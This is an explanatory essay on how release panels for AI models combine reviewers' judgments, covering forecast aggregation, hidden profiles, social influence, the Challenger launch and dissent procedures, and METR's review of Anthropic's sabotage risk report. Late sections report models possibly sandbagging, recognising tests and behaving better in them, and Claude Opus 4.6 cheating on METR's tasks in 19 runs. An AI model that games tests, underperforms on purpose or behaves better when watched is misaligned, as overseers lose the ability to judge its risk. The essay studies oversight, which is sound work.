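*Aggregating forecasts* describes a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds and makes it more extreme by multiplying its logarithm by a factor fitted to the data. The best values for this factor were between 1.161 and 3.921. The method beat the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. It did so even though its statistical assumptions didn't fit the real forecasts.

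In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain why the correction helps. First, a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards 50%. This pull affects the mean but not the median, and arguably not the average of the log odds. Second, each forecaster hedges because they know only part of the evidence, but the group knows more and should hedge less. This second reason applies to all three methods.

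The running example shows how large the second effect can be. Taken alone, one reviewer's flag means a 31% chance that the model is dangerous. If all five reviewers flag it and each honestly reports 31%, any average of their reports is also 31%. But because their errors are independent, the true chance is 99%. If all five had relied on the same test, 31% would have been correct, and making it more extreme would have been a mistake.

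The usual correction would move the estimate in the wrong direction here, even if the reviewers' errors were independent. It pushes every probability below 50% towards zero, so a factor of 2 would turn 31% into 16%. But when most models are safe, an estimate well below 50% can still be a warning. The reviewers' evidence had tripled the estimated risk from a starting point of 10%, and combining their evidence should have raised it further.

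This matters less for the questions researchers used to develop these methods. Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, mostly about events between a month and a year away. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is far below that probability range.

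Scores on 69 events can hardly show which method is best for rare disasters. If each event had a true chance of 1%, there would be an even chance that none of the 69 happened. If none did, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time would score better than one who correctly said 1%.

The size of the correction also matters far more for small risks. Applied to the combined estimate of 0.8%, the lowest factor in the range gives about 0.35%, and the highest gives about one in 200 million. No company should release a model based on the second figure when one of its five reviewers had said 20%. The plain mean is probably the safest of these methods for release decisions because it preserves a warning from one informed reviewer, though it also produces more false blocks when that reviewer is merely anxious.

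### Voting on reasons or on the release

Reviewers can also disagree about why a model is unsafe, and then the result depends on what the company asks them to vote on. Suppose a model must meet three conditions before release, and each of three reviewers thinks it fails a different one.

| | Do the safeguards stop outside attackers? | Would monitoring catch harmful actions by the model? | Is the biological risk within the limit? | Release the model? |
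|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three reviewers oppose the release. Depending on whether the chair wanted to launch, they could truthfully report either that a majority considered every condition met or that the reviewers unanimously opposed the release.

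List and Pettit (2002) give a matching example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The employees must judge whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can afford it. The problem was discovered in courts with several judges, where a majority can agree with each step of a legal argument while a different majority rejects its conclusion.

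The same problem can arise under voting rules other than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn the members' consistent opinions into a consistent group opinion if it treats all members alike, decides every question in the same way, and accepts any consistent set of opinions. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* points out that this applies to real panels of experts. A company has to give up at least one of these requirements, and usually chooses between voting only on the conditions and voting only on the release.

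The two procedures make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three reviewers judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and a dangerous model is one that fails exactly one condition.

| What the majority decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition separately | 8.3% | 28% |
| The release itself | 4.5% | 48% |

Voting on the release as a whole is more cautious than voting on each condition, because a reviewer who doubts any one condition votes against the release. If one model in ten is dangerous, voting on the release is the better choice when a bad release is more than about 47 times as harmful as blocking a safe model. Votes on the conditions are still useful because engineers can use them to see what to fix. A company can collect both, but it should decide beforehand which vote counts, or its leaders can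 pick whichever gives the answer they want.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the conflict can't arise if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Reviewers who differ only in how cautious they are could stand in such a line, and the majority would agree with the middle reviewer on every question. The three reviewers in the table can't, because each is alone in rejecting something, and a reviewer who is alone in saying no must stand at one of the line's two ends.

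A panel of specialists is especially likely to split this way, since each knows most about the dangers in their own field. If each reviewer in the table is the specialist on the condition they reject, two non-specialists outvote the specialist on every condition. Weighting votes by accuracy would correct this. A specialist who is right 90% of the time on their own condition has a weight of 2.20, while two colleagues who are each right 65% of the time have a combined weight of 1.24. The model would fail all three conditions, in line with the unanimous vote against release.

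## Whether reviewers should discuss before they judge

The main reason to let reviewers talk before they vote is that two non-specialists are less likely to outvote a specialist who has explained the problem to them. The main reason against it is that people who hear one another's opinions start to copy them, and five reviewers who copy one another give little more information than one.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

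Suppose five reviewers have all seen the same two reassuring test results, and each has also seen one warning sign that nobody else has. Each reassuring result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 3, and each warning sign multiplies them by 3. Each reviewer starts at odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. Someone who knew about all five warning signs would put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%.

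If reviewers flag any model whose risk they put above 5%, none of them flags this one, so it is released even if a single flag is enough to block it. The average of their estimates is 3.6%, which is also below the threshold. The danger becomes apparent only when someone considers the warning signs together.

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts a group holds collectively favour one answer but the facts each member holds favour another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves this problem. Students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each.

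In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each person. The four members together still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
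|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Split facts that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Split facts that divided support between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Of the groups whose facts were split among members, 18% chose the best candidate. All seven groups that did so began with at least two members who already preferred that candidate. Most groups chose whoever had the most support at the start. After the discussion, members remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand, but no more of the facts that only one member had brought.

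Facts that all the reviewers know are more likely to come up in discussion than facts only one of them knows, partly because more people can mention them. If each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has an 83% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one of them has a 30% chance. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list two further causes from earlier research: members have too much to remember, and they remember best what supports their first impression.

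Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose members each knew only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts they all knew than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

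These experiments are a hard test because the researchers deliberately divided the facts in a misleading way. A release panel whose members have all read the whole file is closer to the table's first row. A panel that divides a long safety case among its members is closer to the other two rows, and it depends on discussion to combine what they have read.

Asking for private verdicts first doesn't solve this. The students wrote down their preferences privately before they talked, and most groups whose members had been given different facts still chose wrongly. Writing down a verdict may make the problem worse, since people tend to interpret new facts in favour of a choice they have already made. Reviewers therefore need to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

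The chair can help by choosing how to word the question. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. "Is the risk above the limit?" fits that description better than "Are we comfortable with this release?" A company could also appoint a devil's advocate. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are more misleading.

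### When reviewers copy one another

The best-known evidence against sharing opinions is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. In sessions of 12, the students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the average of the group's answers, all 12 answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

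When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident. The error of the group's combined answer did not fall significantly, and the true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers. A decision-maker who consulted such a group would have heard more agreement and confidence without getting a better answer.

The reason is an identity that holds for any set of estimates, if errors are squared:

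average individual error = error of the average + diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. In the earlier example, a safeguard stops 90% of attacks and five reviewers estimate 78%, 84%, 90%, 93% and 95%, with an average of 88%. The average individual error is 42.8, which is the error of the average (4) plus the diversity (38.8). If all five see the average and adopt it, the individual error falls from 42.8 to 4, and four of the five have improved. But the panel's answer is still 88%, and the company's leaders now see all five reviewers agree on a wrong figure.

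This may be why some experiments appear to contradict Lorenz and colleagues. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people judged a proportion on a scale of 0 to 100, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they interacted with others. That figure measures individual error, which can fall as people move towards the group even if the group's average doesn't change.

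Whether influence helps also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached that conclusion from a mathematical model. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found support for it in four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people had guessed far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, but equal influence worked better when the guesses were spread more evenly.

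Estimates of small risks often have a long tail like this, as did the five earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.1% to 20%. In these experiments, unequal influence helps because it keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average. But on a release panel, the highest estimate may come from the only reviewer who has found the flaw.

### Voting in turn at the FDA

Copying does particular damage when people vote one after another. Suppose the five reviewers from the earlier examples, who are each right 80% of the time, announce their verdicts in turn, and the rarity of dangerous models exactly offsets the greater harm of a bad release. If the first two agree, the third reviewer's evidence can't outweigh theirs. A sensible third reviewer will agree with them whatever the file suggested, and so will the fourth and fifth. (Reviewers who find the case evenly balanced go by their own evidence.)

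| | All vote at once | Vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 93% |
| All five agree | 33% of cases | 68% of cases |
| A unanimous panel is right | 99.9% | 94% |

When reviewers vote in turn, the majority is almost as accurate as before, but a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that they are right. Adding reviewers doesn't help much. The majority is right at most about 94% of the time, however many reviewers vote in turn, whereas the majority of nine reviewers who vote at once is right 98% of the time.

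Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud in turn. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting because it worried that early votes influenced later ones. Members still discuss the drug before voting, and each explains their vote for the record afterward.

Economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later analysed votes from these committees and concluded that some members who voted in turn had followed earlier votes instead of their own assessments. This supports the FDA's reason for the change but doesn't establish that the committees' advice became more accurate. Members who vote simultaneously can also still copy opinions they heard during the discussion.

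### What people gain by talking

The students in Zurich saw only numbers, and people who talk can also tell one another how sure they are and why. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs of people watch two brief displays and decide which one contained a faint target. Each person chose alone, and the two talked only if they disagreed. The results fitted a model in which people share how confident they are, and the pair's sensitivity (how well it detects small differences) is:

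s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two members' own sensitivities. A pair of two equally sensitive members is 41% more sensitive than either member alone. If one member is only 30% as sensitive as the other, the pair is 8% less sensitive than its better member. Discussion helps only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better members did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly made some people's displays harder to read. When this left one member with less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member alone. The people with the harder displays didn't know that their view was poor, so they couldn't adjust their confidence. A reviewer who has unknowingly read a faulty test report is in a similar position.

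Pairs did not benefit from exchanging only their choices, but they did benefit from talking, even when they never learned whether they had been right. This is encouraging for release reviewers, who seldom learn whether their own judgments were right.

*Does interaction matter* later challenged the need for discussion by testing whether a pair could simply take the more confident person's answer. This worked as well as talking when the two people were nearly equally reliable, but talking worked better when their reliability differed, apparently because it let them judge how far to trust each other's confidence. However, Koriat found that confidence is a poor guide on misleading questions.

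Larger groups can gain from talking too. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone privately answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterwards, everyone privately answered all eight again.

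The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. But with only one or two groups, the agreed answers were no better than the average of the same five or ten people's first answers. A company with a single panel of five therefore can't count on the 49% reduction, which would take about 20 reviewers.

The answers people give privately after a discussion are more useful to such a company. Individuals' errors fell by 31% after discussion. Averaging the revised answers also gave better results overall than averaging the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. On questions the groups had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of the average by less than 3%, so the benefit came from the discussion and not from more time to think.

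Discussion made the members of each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart. Pier and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a setting closer to a release review. They recruited experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers into four panels that scored the same grant applications. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. An applicant who saw only one panel's scores would have overestimated how certain the verdict was.

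This divergence helped in Navajas and colleagues' study because the errors of separate groups partly cancelled out. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. A single panel at a grant agency or an AI company can diverge in the same way, but there are no other panels to offset its errors.

### Discussion among judges of AI debates

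*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers to a question about a scientific or technological development, and non-experts judged which answer was right. Some of them then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four.

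These judges became more accurate after reading the debate but not after discussing it. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading and 62.2% after the discussion. Carro and colleagues report the largest gains for voting, partly because the voting groups started from a lower accuracy. A plain vote ended at 62.5% and a vote weighted by confidence at 65.3%, only slightly better than discussion. Discussion could add less because everyone had read the same debate and there were few unshared facts to bring out.

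The researchers also built panels of AI judges and told some of them to begin with a false belief about the subject. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time if the panel needed a consensus and 25% if it didn't.

Mixing models made discussion more useful. Panels of seven judges drawn from several companies' models improved from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of the same model fell from 51% to 48%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the single-model panels, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A company that lets AI reviewers discuss cases should therefore use different models and shouldn't make them agree.

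### Writing, talking and writing again

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the mid-twentieth century, is meant to let experts learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer privately, then a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, so nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person. The experts then revise their answers over one or more further rounds. In early laboratory versions, people exchanged only numbers, which would do little to solve a hidden profile.

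*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that neither open discussion nor an exchange of numbers is always better, and that this explains why experiments have contradicted one another. The IDEA protocol combines the two. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a best estimate, a lowest and highest plausible value, and reasons.
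2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group talks about why they differ, what evidence each person has and how each understood the question.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them.

Nobody has to agree at any point. The experiment in Buenos Aires followed nearly the same order, except that its groups also had to settle on an answer. The private revisions were the most accurate.

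### A timetable for a release review

A company with five reviewers could adapt the protocol as follows. The number of days is a guess and would depend on the size of the file.

| Working day | What happens | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Reviewers read a common core of the file and their assigned parts alone | Who read what |
| 6 | All reviewers submit, by the same deadline, the facts they think matter most and their estimate of the chance that the model exceeds the risk limit | First reports |
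| 7 | A coordinator without a vote merges the lists and marks each fact that only one reviewer reported | The merged list |
| 8 | The panel discusses the marked facts first, then the reasons for differing estimates | Questions, answers and requests for more tests |
| 9 | Reviewers check disputed points and submit new estimates and verdicts at the same moment | Second reports, with a reason for each change |

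Everyone writes before the discussion, so no reviewer sets the starting point for the rest. On day 8, whoever found a marked fact presents it, even if they support the release, because a reviewer left to choose would be more likely to mention evidence for their own side. The chair and other senior people speak last. The coordinator should identify who found each fact, so that others know whom to question, but not who made each estimate.

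The coordinator should also circulate all five estimates instead of their average. In the Zurich experiment, the truth moved further towards the edge of the range of students' answers when they saw only the average. A few very high guesses could also make the average badly wrong. For the question about murders, the mean of the first answers was 838, while the true figure was 198.

This procedure takes three working days longer than a vote on day 6. If writing, discussion and revision take each of the five reviewers an extra day and a half, they spend 7.5 more working days in total, about a tenth of what the outside team spent on DeepMind's safety case. The added time is acceptable for a launch but not for an emergency withdrawal.

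Reviewers may still need to meet when their first estimates agree. In the hidden profile described above, all five privately arrive at the same 3.6%. The merged list is a better guide to whether they should meet. If it contains no important fact that only one reviewer reported, the meeting has much less to add.

The decider should see both sets of reports. Agreement on day 6 is stronger evidence than agreement on day 9, because the reviewers hadn't yet influenced one another. If one reviewer's estimate falls from 20% to 1% between the two reports, the decider should look for the fact that explains it. If the record contains only "persuaded by colleagues", the decider should still address the original 20% estimate. A company that tests its panel on old safety cases with planted flaws could also compare the accuracy of the two sets to find out whether discussion is worth the three days.

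## What to do when reviewers disagree

After writing down, discussing and revising their views, five reviewers may still disagree about whether to release a model. The company's next step should depend on why they disagree.

Reviewers may disagree because they know different facts. If one has read test transcripts that the others haven't, the others should read them too. They may also interpret the same facts differently, in which case another test could settle the matter. Or they may agree about the danger but accept different levels of risk. Someone with the authority to set a limit then has to choose one.

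A company can find out whether reviewers disagree about a model's risk or about how much risk is acceptable by asking each for the facts they relied on, their estimate of the risk, and the limit above which they would block the model. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 4% and would block anything above 1%, while another puts it at 0.5% and would block anything above 2%. If they swapped limits, the first would still block the model and the second would still release it, so their dispute is about the model's risk. If their estimates were instead 1.5% and 1.2%, swapping limits would reverse both verdicts, so their dispute would be about the limit, and another month of testing would do little to settle it.

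When the dispute is about the model, the company needs a test whose result the two reviewers predict differently. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the security systems in OpenAI's honeypot tests. One reviewer might conclude that the model behaves well and another that it recognised the tests, and both would have expected that result. Suppose they design a more realistic honeypot, and the first reviewer thinks the model has a 5% chance of attacking while the second thinks it has a 50% chance. An attack would multiply the odds in favour of the second reviewer's explanation by 10, and no attack would roughly halve them.

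Sometimes nobody can design such a test, because the model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI lists one possible response, which is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. This favours the more worried reviewer until someone finds better evidence.

A dispute about the limit should go to the decider, who should set a limit that also applies to the next model. Otherwise the company can pick whatever limit allows it to release the current model.

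### What each response does to the errors

Suppose two reviewers from the running example examine 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. They disagree about 32 models on average, of which 3.2 are dangerous. This is the same 10% share as before the review, because a flag and an approval from equally accurate reviewers cancel out. The table compares what the company could do with those 32 models. As before, the last two columns show the total harm, measured in false blocks, if a bad release is 20 or 100 times as harmful as a false block.

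| Response to the disagreement | Bad releases | False blocks | Cost at 20 times | Cost at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with the dissent on record | 3.2 | 0 | 64 | 320 |
| Hold every disputed model | 0 | 28.8 | 29 | 29 |
| The chair backs one of the two at random | 1.6 | 14.4 | 46 | 174 |
| A third, equally accurate reviewer decides | 0.6 | 5.8 | 19 | 70 |
| A new test that is right 90% of the time decides | 0.3 | 2.9 | 9 | 35 |
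| Release with limits | 3.2, each doing a fifth of the harm | 28.8 needless limits, each costing a fifth of a false block | 19 | 70 |

Averaging isn't in the table because it can't distinguish between the disputed models. If both reviewers report honest probabilities, one says 31% and the other 2.7% whenever they disagree, so the average is about 17%. The company would then release all 32 models or none of them.

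A chair who studies the file independently is as useful as a third reviewer. A chair who has only heard the reviewers argue may do no better than chance, and is likely to favour the more senior or more confident one. The same is true of an executive. Escalation works best for disputes about the limit, since an executive has more authority than the reviewers but seldom knows more about the model.

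At a cost ratio of 20, calling a third reviewer is clearly better than holding every model, as it is with disputed mammograms. The new test is better still, even if delaying a safe model counts as a tenth of a false block, which would add about 3 to the test's total. At a ratio of 100, nothing in the table beats holding all 32 models. A model that a third reviewer approved would still have a 1-in-37 chance of being dangerous, which is too high to justify releasing it, so the third review would not change the company's decision. A test would be worth running at that ratio only if it were right more than about 92% of the time.

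These figures assume that errors by the third reviewer or the new test are independent of the first two reviewers' errors, which is unlikely if the third reviewer reads the same faulty report.

Recording a dissent can shorten the harm from a release, even though it doesn't change the release. The dissenter can write down what they expect to see after launch if they are right, such as a certain kind of attack getting past the monitors. The company then knows what to watch for and when to withdraw the model.

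### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between booster segments would stiffen in the cold and seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak past the seals. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least that warm.

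Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged this advice on a conference call. They pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then polled the four managers but not the engineers, and all four supported the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a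 vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it.

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold. When there is little evidence, whoever has to prove their case usually loses, so this shift alone may have been enough to reverse the recommendation. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer for the same reason.

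The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials with the final say didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. Those officials included Jesse Moore, the head of the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, its manager in Houston. Marshall's managers had treated the question as settled at their level. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

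A graph of all the flights might have settled the argument that night. The engineers and managers compared only the temperatures of flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be well under 1%.

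This was therefore mostly a dispute about how to interpret evidence that NASA and Thiokol already had, and the managers used their rank to settle it. Waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with the disaster. We can't tell from one disaster how often engineers' warnings are right, and NASA would have flown much less if it had heeded every warning. But the officials who should have weighed that trade-off never had the chance.

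A minority's objections might never reach an AI company's leadership. OpenAI's published rules, for example, don't appear to require the chair of its Safety Advisory Group to pass them on.

### NASA's formal dissents

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that, once again, engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

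NASA later wrote a dissent procedure into its rules for managing space projects. Team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it. If time is short, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. Managers must record their decision, and a dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

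To write the memo, both sides have to work out whether they disagree about the facts or something else. Notifying a second level of management makes it harder for one manager to hide the dispute, as happened before the Challenger launch.

NASA handled a public disagreement in much this way in 2006. Bryan O'Connor, its safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, arguing that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the heat shield was damaged. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but didn't appeal, partly because the crew had that refuge. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

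Accepting a risk to an expensive vehicle was a value judgment that came with the administrator's job, and Griffin made it without claiming to understand foam better than they did. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right, because a launch with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster would end well 98% of the time.

In February 2009, NASA postponed the launch of the shuttle Discovery after a review meeting that lasted nearly 14 hours. A piece had broken off a valve in Endeavour's fuel system on the previous mission, and nobody knew how dangerous a similar break would be on the next. Engineers ran more tests and found a better way to detect cracks in the valves, and Discovery flew on 15 March. The dispute was about facts that a few weeks of work could uncover, so a delay was the right remedy.

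These cases show that senior people at NASA could object openly and keep their jobs. They reveal less about junior engineers, who have more to lose, or about how often objections led NASA to change a decision.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a formal dissent procedure for more than four decades. Its staff can decline to concur with a document before the agency issues it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion.

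The agency then appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision, including someone chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel investigates and writes a report, and a senior manager decides what to do. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. A release review could use both stages, one before launch and one afterwards, when the company can still restrict the model.

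Employees file only a few such opinions in most years, and the agency can hear a dissent and still reject it. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013. Peck argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should close until its owner showed it was safe. The NRC rejected the argument and then, in 2014, Peck's appeal, and the plant stayed open. The agency thought that earlier studies of a larger fault already covered the danger, so the two sides disagreed partly about which analysis should apply.

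Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success, but it took about a decade. He warned in the early 1990s that cracked tubes in steam generators might fail during an accident. In 2001 a group from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the agency's basic approach but found that several of his concerns deserved more work, and the staff then took it on. An AI model may be obsolete in a year, so a lab would need an answer in days or weeks.

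Fear of retaliation may also keep the number of dissents down. An internal NRC study in 2018 gathered accounts from employees who believed speaking up had damaged their careers. The agency forbids retaliation, but a poor performance review can have many explanations, and a dissenter may never be able to prove that retaliation was the real one.

At NASA and the NRC, someone more senior or less involved reviews a dissent, but the dissenter has no veto. This kind of review can prevent some bad releases without letting one anxious person block everything. The benefit depends on whether the second review brings in new evidence or someone who hasn't already formed a view.

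### Channels for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees ask for summaries of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive details. Employees who think OpenAI has broken the framework or is applying it badly can report this under its Raising Concerns Policy, including anonymously through a hotline.

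Anthropic describes three channels for its staff: an alert system for emergencies, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Violation reports can go to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates, even on reports that turn out to be unfounded.

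California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and forbids retaliation against them.

Most of these channels are meant for reporting misconduct or danger, and a dissent may involve neither. A reviewer may think that colleagues followed every rule, argued in good faith and still misjudged the model. Reporting them for a violation would be unfair, and nobody has to answer a concern raised in a general forum. NASA's joint memo would suit that reviewer better.

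Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff check each report for weak methods and missing evidence. Their feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before those two approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive it afterwards. At least 200 employees can read the final version without redactions, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing if their objection had disappeared.

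### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic's policy also calls for external reviewers to publicly list the key claims they dispute and explain why. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one.

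METR had reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic (2025) and published two more reviews in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that the model could automate research in sensitive fields.

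METR graded each objection by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant one cast real doubt on a claim, and a critical one would have made METR reject the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the first review and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests.

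| METR's objection | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The main argument looked for the origin of bad goals in one stage of training and neglected others | Revised the report | METR dropped a significant issue |
| The report didn't specify clearly what abilities sabotage would require | Revised the report | METR dropped a significant issue |
| Readers couldn't tell how far training tasks rewarded power-seeking | Privately shared more results and described a human check | METR reduced the issue from significant to minor |
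| The model may recognise tests and behave better in them | Did not resolve the objection | Still a significant issue |
| A survey with one missing answer was reported as unanimous | METR expected a correction | METR left the issue out of its updated review |

Anthropic's revisions to the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR dropped several of its other objections once it learned something that Anthropic already knew. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points.

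Sharing facts can also raise new doubts. One of Anthropic's experiments tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

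The dispute about whether the model recognises tests lasted because the two sides interpreted the same results differently. Anthropic thought it had largely dealt with the problem by generating new test scenarios on each run. METR thought the model could still tell they were artificial. It had seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, including 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though the conditions weren't identical. METR proposed measuring how often the model recognises tests and how this changes its behaviour, and setting aside some tests that developers would never use to improve a model. These proposals could produce evidence that would change one side's mind.

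### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

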